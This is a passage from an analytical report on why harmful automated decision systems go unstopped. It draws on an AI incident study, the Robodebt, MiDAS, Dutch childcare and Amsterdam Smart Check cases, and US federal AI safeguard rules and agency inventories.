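Perez divides the 972 incidents without a stop into two groups. In 340, someone could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power to stop the system, but nobody did. In the other 632, no stop was available, though one could have been put in place. For 126 of these, the technology still had to be built. For the remaining 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry out a stop or require one.

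He classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. This offers limited reassurance, because his "possible but absent" category includes technology that nobody has yet built.

The back-pay fault at the housing agency could fall into either group. If the director can pause the software but keeps waiting for more evidence, the agency needs a trigger that obliges her to act, and a new legal power would not help. If only the provider is allowed to switch the software off, and it refuses, the agency needs more authority.

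Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case. Its weaknesses were public. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared its scores with what more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the next two years. The scores correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, and they wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 40* describes a 2018 Dartmouth College study in which 462 untrained people read short descriptions of defendants and estimated their risk of reoffending. Their pooled judgement was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS.

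Perez argues that courts kept using COMPAS because they had made it part of their work without creating any body to review, suspend or withdraw it. But by his own definition, COMPAS seems at least partly to be a case where a way to stop the system existed and wasn't used. In *Loomis*, the court could have barred judges from using the score but chose to allow it with warnings. A new review body might also have allowed it.

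Many other incidents are just as hard to classify. Perez gives the example of an operator that could shut down its own system but has no legal duty to do so. One reader would call that stop available, and another would say that nobody had the authority to require it. The two models disagreed on this boundary in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so he thinks the true number of absent stops can only be higher than 632. The boundary is especially hard to draw for public agencies, because an agency can often stop using its own software without being ordered to.

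### How the balance changes with the kind of system

Perez also sorted the incidents by how independently the system acted. He calls a system *agentic* if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, as a self-driving car does. *Assistive* systems help a person decide, and the rest are *non-agentic*. He reports how often each kind was stopped and, where there was no stop, what was missing. The table's figures for unused stops were derived from his by subtraction.

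| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Among cases where a stop was absent, authority was the missing element in 87% of the non-agentic cases but only 14% of the agentic ones. By type of harm, authority was missing in 92% of economic cases, 90% of societal cases and 83% of informational cases, but only 20% of physical cases. A court order can make a company withdraw a scoring tool, but it cannot help a car detect a lorry that its cameras have missed.

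The figure for agentic systems comes from only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents, the kind an office would use. "Physical harm" is also broader than it sounds. In 18 of the 51 physical harm cases where technology was missing, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and most of those harms were self-harm or resulted from medical advice.

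The assistive row is probably the most relevant to government, since the housing software and many risk scores help a person to decide. In 103 of the 162 assistive incidents where the system wasn't stopped (64%), a way to stop it was available and nobody used it. The same was true of 47 of the 82 such agentic incidents. Across all groups, incidents with no way to stop the system outnumber those where nobody used one, but only because the non-agentic group is so large. On these figures, an agency with decision-support software should worry at least as much about why its managers don't use their existing powers as about whether they need new ones.

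That conclusion is tentative. The models' classifications matched less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it, and Perez's method for settling disputed cases moved some of them into the unused column. He may also have put some risk scores in the non-agentic group, because he contrasts agentic systems with tools that only return an output for a person to act on.

Systems that act more autonomously were also stopped more often, in 32% of agentic incidents compared with 18% of non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of these systems or because the systems are more dangerous. Newer incidents may change these rates. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July includes a group of incidents in which AI agents or AI-assisted systems acted on accounts, infrastructure or money, and most of the roundup's entries came too late to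 be in Perez's copy of the database.

### How reliable the figures are

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80% of the time would agree in about two-thirds of incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for the three questions was a modest 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, although Perez notes that it can understate agreement when one answer dominates. In his last pilot, kappa for what stopped the system was 0.77, so the categories worked much less well on the full set.

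Perez is the sole author of the study, a preprint, and he alone checked the models' work. He re-examined 24 incidents on which both models had agreed and corrected five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake. He deliberately chose harder cases, so one in five is not the error rate for the whole set. Among the 677 incidents that the models classified identically, 83% had no stop. This suggests that the disputed cases do not explain the result, but both models may still have made the same errors on these incidents.

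The finding that authority is usually what is missing is less secure, because it depends partly on how Perez had the models classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes. He instructed them to treat it as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a law requiring platforms to remove the material and a remedy that worked across borders. Such content makes up a large part of the database. Atherton (2026), of the Responsible AI Collaborative, describes deepfake-enabled fraud as the largest group among the 108 entries added between November 2025 and January 2026.

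Perez tested the rule by recounting as technical gaps all 78 cases in which he had used it to settle a disagreement, which lowered the share of cases with missing authority from 80% to 68%. But the models also applied the rule, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical gaps would reduce the share to 41%, and leaving them out would reduce it to 67%. Leaving them out seems better for government systems, because we can't learn from a scammer's deepfake whether an agency can stop its own software.

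A larger problem is that the database contains only reported incidents. If the housing manager paused the software after twenty overrides and the provider corrected the fault, the episode would probably never appear in the database. The database accepts near harms but does not label them consistently, so nobody can count how many successful stops it includes. The 80% therefore describes only reported incidents, not the chance that a harmful system will go unstopped.

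Better reporting could help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers near-miss reports, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Near-miss reports are the most likely to capture stops that worked. Researchers would also need access to them, and Perez points out that the reporting rules in California, New York and the EU do not provide for publishing the reports.

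Perez gives no separate figures for public agencies. His material on the Open Science Framework, a research registry, is under embargo, so other researchers cannot yet check whether it would let them separate public deployments from private ones. In the AI Incident Database, the *São Paulo Metro facial recognition system* entry lists the metro company as deployer, and *Incident 11*, on COMPAS, lists the sector as public administration and defence. Researchers could match such details to Perez's classifications by incident number once he releases them. They would have to account for systems that appear more than once, such as COMPAS, and decide how to classify a private supplier working for a court.

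## What official inquiries show about warnings that did not lead to a stop

Incident records can show that nobody stopped a harmful system, as Perez found in about 80% of his cases, but they seldom show who knew about the fault beforehand. Official inquiries can establish this because they obtain internal emails and compel witnesses to testify. The fullest such record concerns Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts. The records on Michigan's MiDAS software and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are less complete.

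Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used machine learning. Both applied rules that people had written, and Robodebt's central rule was a division that anyone could check by hand. The cases are still relevant because approval, review, appeal and pause are the same intervention points whether software follows written rules or patterns learned from data. A written rule should be easier to stop, because its faults are easier to find and explain.

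### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover suspected overpayments of benefits. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved, describes the method. The software divided a person's earnings for a whole tax year, taken from tax-office records, evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income she had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked her to show that she had not under-reported her income. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment.

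Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly declaring no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would calculate that she had failed to declare A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

Averaging income is reliable only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Over a full year the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least. The average overstates their income in those fortnights, so the errors mostly went against them. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social-security researcher Peter Whiteford called the process "completely flawed" and said it had long been known that many recipients' earnings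 were not stable.

The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old to defend themselves. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

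| When | Who could have intervened | What they knew or heard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Department of Social Services | Averaging might be unlawful | Work on the proposal continued |
| February 2015 | Minister for Social Services | Averaging needed new legislation | He approved further work |
| March 2015 | Cabinet's budget committee | The submission did not mention averaging | The committee approved the scheme |
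| January to April 2017 | Department of Human Services and the Ombudsman | Public complaints, and a misleading account of the legal advice | The department paused the scheme, then resumed it |
| From 2017 | Department of Human Services | Tribunal rulings against averaged debts | It kept using averaging |
| September 2019 | The government | The Solicitor-General's advice that aspects of averaging were unlawful | It abandoned the method |

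### How the scheme survived a pause

In 2014, before Robodebt began, the Department of Social Services, which did not run the scheme, obtained advice that using averages to calculate entitlements might not comply with the law. In February 2015 its minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief on the proposal. According to the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023, the brief indicated that averaging would require legislation and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. Morrison approved further work and agreed that the departments should prepare legislative changes for him.

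The proposal reached Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee in March, in one of 51 budget submissions on social services. The submission did not mention averaging or the legal problem, so ministers who relied on it did not know about the method and could not object to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the submission.

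By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn public criticism for its errors and some suggestions that it was unlawful. Human Services paused the whole scheme in January 2017, which it had the means and authority to do. But it used the pause to fix problems with recipients' experience and left the averaging in place.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees government departments, then opened an investigation. At a meeting on 16 January, Social Services officials did not tell his staff about the 2014 advice. When his office asked for legal advice in February, the department sent the 2014 advice together with new advice from 2017. It said that Human Services had revised its plans since 2014 to address the legal concern. The Royal Commission found that this was false, that the 2017 advice was wrong, and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced that advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission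 later found that Serena Wilson, an official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. Human Services resumed it, and it ran for more than two more years. The pause may have made the scheme harder to challenge, because the department could now cite a favourable review. If the housing agency requires a signature to restart its software, that adds little protection when the officials who want the software back choose what evidence the person signing will see.

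The department also hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. The Royal Commission found that PwC had largely completed a report, and that the department paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. It also found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to provide it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission obtained eight documents from PwC, none of which recorded such an instruction, and concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

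### Tribunal rulings that settled one debt at a time

People who received a demand could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal held these first reviews in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. A party who disagreed with the result could ask for a second review.

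In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled against debts based on averaging. Human Services gave up the individual debts and did not appeal against his decisions or similar ones that followed. An appeal would have brought the rulings to public attention. According to the Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging.

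Some of the officials who most needed to read the rulings also never did so. Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews of disputed decisions. She admitted at the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that robodebts could not be legally enforced (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

An unusually high number of successful appeals can warn an agency of a fault, but the figures are easy to misread. *Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, from the left-wing newspaper Green Left, reports that the tribunal set aside 960 decisions in 2,699 appeals over welfare debts and varied another 132, so applicants got a different result in about 40% of appeals. But these figures cover every kind of welfare debt, and the tribunal could set aside a debt for financial hardship even if the calculation was correct. To learn whether averaging was the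 problem, someone had to read the decisions and group them by reason.

A tribunal helps only the people who appeal, even if it always decides correctly. The 960 successful applicants would equal about 0.25% of the 381,000 people from whom the government wrongly recovered money, although the appeals covered only part of the time the scheme ran. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court said the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions". The court said the Commonwealth could instead have appealed those decisions so that a court could settle whether averaging was legal.

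The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would help warnings reach people with authority, but none of the Commission's recommendations gives anyone the power to pause an automated scheme. The closest is a policy that staff should generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it. That would protect the person disputing the debt, but the system would continue to produce similar debts.

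### How Robodebt ended and who faced consequences

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government later announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, cancel those it had raised, and repay what it had collected. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with the scheme's victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government acknowledged failings in the checks that should have stopped the scheme long before the court ruled, and accepted all the recommendations at least in principle.

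Holding individuals responsible took much longer. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to act. After complaints, an independent inspector found that the head of the anti-corruption commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals, and a new investigation began in April 2025.

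In its 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred no one for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they made to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. An official deciding in 2015 whether to pass on a legal warning would therefore have had little reason to fear prosecution for staying silent, even if an inquiry later established what had happened.

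### Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that point to one cause of the 93% error rate in MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings. The US$47 million system had trouble importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed.

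The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 cases in which the computer had identified possible fraud and staff had played some part. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872 of those, or 47.5%. This figure was interim, which may explain why it differs from the 44% that Crootof and colleagues cite.

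In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. This was Robodebt's mistake applied to a shorter period, and it accounts for about 4,950 wrong accusations. Staff involvement had not prevented any of them, so a rule against basing fraud findings on averaged wages would probably have helped more than asking staff to be more careful.

Appeals gave a warning in Michigan too. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. Open Minds is wrong to call this a 92% error rate, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. The 93% figure is better evidence because it comes from the agency's review of fully automated cases, whether or not the accused had appealed.

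The auditor found in April 2016 that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people adequate notice of the accusations against them, which prevented many from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency also needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud. If people do not know there is a decision to contest, few will appeal, and the agency may take the low number of appeals as a sign that its decisions are sound.

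The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, before either of these audit reports appeared. It reviewed more than 20,000 of the automated cases in 2016, and in May 2017 it expected to finish the others by the end of July. Someone wrongly accused in late 2013 could therefore have waited more than three years for a review. Michigan Public (2016) reported in December that US Representative Sander Levin wanted the state to re-examine all its fraud findings without waiting for people to demand it.

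Open Minds says that MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, while Bridge Michigan says that it flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The larger number may include cases that involved staff. Michigan agreed to wide-ranging reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for US$20 million in 2022. That year it also began work with Deloitte on a US$78 million replacement for the software, according to a letter from the agency's director, Dale (2023). The agency had ended one use of MiDAS seven years before that work began, but it kept the system.

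### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles to try to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The algorithm's use became public in 2019, and the whole government resigned in 2021.

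If the accusations came at a steady rate, there were about 5,800 a year, so stopping the system a year earlier could have spared thousands of families. The resignation held ministers responsible but came far too late to prevent the harm. The Pulitzer Center's brief account of the affair doesn't cover who raised concerns inside the government, or what officials knew about why the algorithm had selected a family, so it is weaker evidence than Robodebt about why nobody stopped the system sooner.

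### Why individual corrections did not reach the system

In Australia and Michigan, people won appeals while the agencies kept using the methods that had produced the errors. The tribunal that saw the fault in Robodebt could cancel a debt but could not order the department to stop averaging income.

Some of the people who understood the fault did have the authority to act. Human Services used its power to pause Robodebt in January 2017. Social Services had the 2014 legal advice and could have given the Ombudsman an accurate account of it. But nothing forced officials to act on an adverse ruling or legal warning, and they were unwilling to act without being forced. A new body with power to halt such schemes might have helped, but officials could have misled it as they misled the Ombudsman.

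An agency could require senior officials to respond in writing whenever a tribunal rejects a method used in many cases, and to suspend that method unless they appeal within a fixed period. This would not give the tribunal control over the agency's software. The agency could still defend a method it believed was lawful, but it could no longer quietly lose individual cases while applying the method to everyone else. However, a mistaken ruling could halt a sound system for a time.

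Inquiries have a weakness as evidence for such reforms because they start from a disaster and look back for warnings. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The few that contained a warning stand out to a reader who knows how the scheme ended. Officials in 2014 saw advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but departments probably receive many similarly tentative warnings about schemes that turn out to be harmless. An inquiry into one failure can't show how often a rule that stopped every doubtful scheme would stop a harmless one.

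Hindsight is less of a problem for the later events. By 2017 the department had tribunal rulings on the exact method it was using, and it was clear at the time that the Ombudsman should receive accurate information. Inquiries can also disagree about individuals. The Royal Commission made findings against all six people it referred, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt conduct by only two, although it applied a specific legal definition of corruption.

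Looking only at failures also makes it hard to tell what helps. Amsterdam is a useful comparison because the city tested a welfare model, found problems and abandoned it.

### What Amsterdam measured before and during its pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of errors, and save €2.4 million a year. An investigator can request bank statements, call applicants in for meetings or visit their homes, so even an investigation that finds nothing burdens the applicant.

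Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, Smart Check used machine learning. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and it scored each application using 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and analysed its results with the city, says applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation. The model did not use gender or nationality directly.

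The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city focused on the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much this choice of measure mattered.

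| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the city's chosen measure, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones. This can happen because, on these figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. When groups differ in this way, making the model fairer on one measure usually makes it less fair on another. The labels recording who warranted investigation were also open to doubt, since the city acknowledged that these judgments were partly subjective.

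Amsterdam also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, while the model more often wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch nationals. The city then changed how much weight the training data gave to applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap between those groups, but the bias against men remained.

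The improvement did not last when the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals. The model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one.

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the new biases. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

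These findings depend partly on trusting the city's figures. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned the totals. The staff couldn't fully reproduce some of their own earlier results, although Lighthouse saw no sign that they had altered the figures. According to Lighthouse, the model also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the model's decisions with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

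### Who stopped Smart Check, and why they could

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. Some of the project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

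The pilot may already have ended when he made his announcement. Lighthouse dates it from June to August 2023, and the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives an end date of September. His announcement therefore seems to have prevented the city from resuming or extending the model's use. This is easier than halting software that decides thousands of cases a month, but it still meant rejecting work on which the city estimated it had spent €535,000.

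Smart Check was easier to stop than Robodebt for several reasons. Amsterdam had decided in advance to measure bias and accuracy, so the results gave Groot Wassink a reason to act before victims had to prove a pattern. He had the authority to end the project and would have had to defend it in public if it continued. The city had caseworkers who could take over. It had also presented Smart Check as an experiment, whereas the Australian government approved Robodebt as a budget measure with expected savings of about A$1 billion.

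The earlier Dutch scandals probably helped too, by making the political risk of continuing much clearer. Public exposure had already stopped other systems. Rotterdam suspended a fraud-detection model after a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse. Sweden's social insurance agency later suspended one after journalists and the data-protection authority examined it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In Amsterdam, the city's own measurements showed the problem during a small pilot, but one case is not enough to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

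Benefits recipients had objected much earlier. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of recipients and their advocates, told the city to discontinue the experiment. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables in response but went ahead with the pilot. The council had no power to stop the project, and an official ended it only when the city's own figures provided grounds to do so.

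When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a decision, even if it didn't look like one. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

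## How weak intervention points combine with other gaps in public agencies

In an agency that lacks the measurements, available caseworkers and political scrutiny that Amsterdam had, intervention points may exist in policy but fail in practice. Audits, public lists of AI systems and officials' statements, most of them from the US federal government in 2025 and 2026, show several such gaps.

The gaps also make one another worse. Reviewers who are short of time don't write down why they overrode the software, so the agency can't count the reasons and has a weak case for hiring more reviewers.

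| Gap | Intervention points it weakens | How it might happen at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Appeal, pause | The agency reasons that a reviewer makes the final decision, so the software needs no fail-safe |
| Missing inventory entry | Appeal, pause | Applicants don't know that software read their payslips |
| Weak contract | Pause | Only the provider can switch the software off for applicants with back pay |
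| No monitoring | Pause | Nobody counts overrides, so nobody knows when they reach twenty |
| Too few staff | Review, pause | Nobody has time to decide applications by hand |
| Blame without control | Override, withdrawal | The agency disciplines a reviewer and keeps the software |

### How human review can remove the duty to have safeguards

M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI, requires minimum safeguards only for high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some kinds of use are high-impact, including many in law enforcement, but an agency may decide that a particular tool is not.

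The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often decided that AI uses presumed to be high-impact are not. Federal agencies must publish a yearly *AI inventory*, a list of the ways they use AI. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the inventory that DHS posted in January 2026 classed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Many of those 46 belonged to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). For most of the 46, DHS said that the tool supported a decision without being its principal basis.

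ICE has used ELITE, a tool from Palantir, since June 2025. It extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to produce leads for officers who arrest and deport people. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, gives two reasons for not classing it as high-impact: the tool only extracts and standardises addresses, and officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions". DHS adds that enforcement decisions rest on the whole investigation.

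This argument is reasonable because software that copies an address from a warrant does less than software that chooses whom to arrest, and an officer can check the address against the document. But a wrong address could send officers to the home of someone who appears in no record, and the DHS entry doesn't include figures on how often officers check or reject addresses.

In an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that people cannot review an AI output independently once they have seen it, because the system has already filtered the information and they can't forget the result. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group.

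Froude's example is a surveillance tower on the border, made by Anduril, that detects people and alerts agents. DHS says the tower isn't high-impact because it only signals the presence of something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. This seems a better example than ELITE, because agents can check an alert but not the stretches of border where the tower sent none. The dispute is then about whether sending agents to a place is already an action with significant effects, or whether only what they do on arrival counts.

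The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Froude's claim that outputs influence the people who review them. An output can influence a decision, however, without being its "principal basis". If a tool changes one decision in twenty, an agency can fairly say that most of its decisions rested on something else. But the definition refers to *a* principal basis, so an officer's judgement and a tool's output could both qualify for the same decision. Showing that an officer reviewed the output therefore doesn't rule out the output as a principal basis. DHS could learn more by withholding a tool's output in some cases and comparing the decisions, as the Wisconsin bail trial did.

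Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classed 35 of its law-enforcement uses of AI as high-impact, including some of its most controversial tools. Froude therefore exaggerates in writing that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact and so avoids the requirements altogether.

DHS used similar reasoning before M-25-21. The Biden administration's equivalent category was "rights-impacting" AI. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reported that DHS had excluded tools from that category because a person reviewed their output, even though the information might feed into an investigation or prosecution.

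DHS cites human review as the reason a tool is not high-impact, but M-25-21 requires training, monitoring, a fail-safe and appeals only for high-impact tools. An agency can therefore rely on human review to avoid the duties that would make it find out whether the review works. The housing agency could make the same argument because a reviewer makes every final decision, even though she agrees with the software 98.8% of the time.

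### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put its safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or safely discontinue those uses. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their published inventories.

| Agency | What it reported or published | What remained open |
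|---|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all safeguards; it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Nothing reported |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with safeguards in place | Monitoring unfinished; no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Four more moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired | No information on appeals for the two other uses |
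| Environmental Protection Agency | One records system reclassified as not high-impact | One deployed use without all the safeguards |
| Energy | Two uses reclassified as not high-impact; one waiver | Nothing further reported |
| General Services Administration | No use ended for non-compliance | An inventory without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, DHS | No updated inventory | Everything |

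FedScoop identified only one waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the Department of Energy had classed that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Agencies reclassified three other uses so that they no longer counted as high-impact, one at the Environmental Protection Agency and two at Energy. Reclassifying a tool isn't necessarily evasion. One of Energy's two was Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant that seems unlikely to usually be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

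FedScoop did not give a government-wide count of missing fail-safes. The clearest case is Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE and CBP agents have used since May 2025 to photograph people and match their faces against government records. DHS classed it as high-impact. Eight months after agents started using it, FedScoop found that ICE had no fail-safe for the app and no appeal process for people it misidentified, and had not finished an impact assessment or a plan for monitoring harm. ICE had not yet broken the rule, because the deadline was two months away.

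DHS updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had by then generally filled in the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses. The update still does not show which uses met the requirements between April and July, or whether DHS should have suspended some of them.

Some of the July changes made oversight harder. CBP moved an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact class without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had completed. ICE moved a licence-plate reader from operational use back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress". M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, but DHS had said that the plate reader became operational in September 2025. The change was a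 partial stop if ICE reduced the project, but only a new label if agents kept using the reader as before.

When DHS downgraded a database of visa applicants, it gave the written reason that officers use the database as an advanced search function. DHS also moved an airport screening tool into the high-impact class, but declared that an appeal process did not apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

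DHS also retired several tools, including ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop reports no official reason for the retirement. A researcher at the Brookings Institution guessed that the score hadn't helped as ICE intended. Without knowing the reason, other agencies with similar scores can't tell whether the tool was inaccurate, unfair, or redundant.

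The deadline did lead agencies to stop some systems, as at Labor. However, M-25-21 lets the agency that wants to keep a system decide how to classify it, whether to call it a pilot, and whether to waive a requirement. An opinion article in Just Security, written about the 2024 version of the policy, describes the pressures on such choices. Managers have spent money and time on the tool, abandoning it looks bad, and budgets are tight. The article proposes an independent commission to review agencies' risk assessments, but notes that creating one would take money and political will.

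### Systems that are missing from the list

If applicants and directors don't know about a piece of software, applicants can't contest it and directors can't pause it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found both problems at the Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans and advice.

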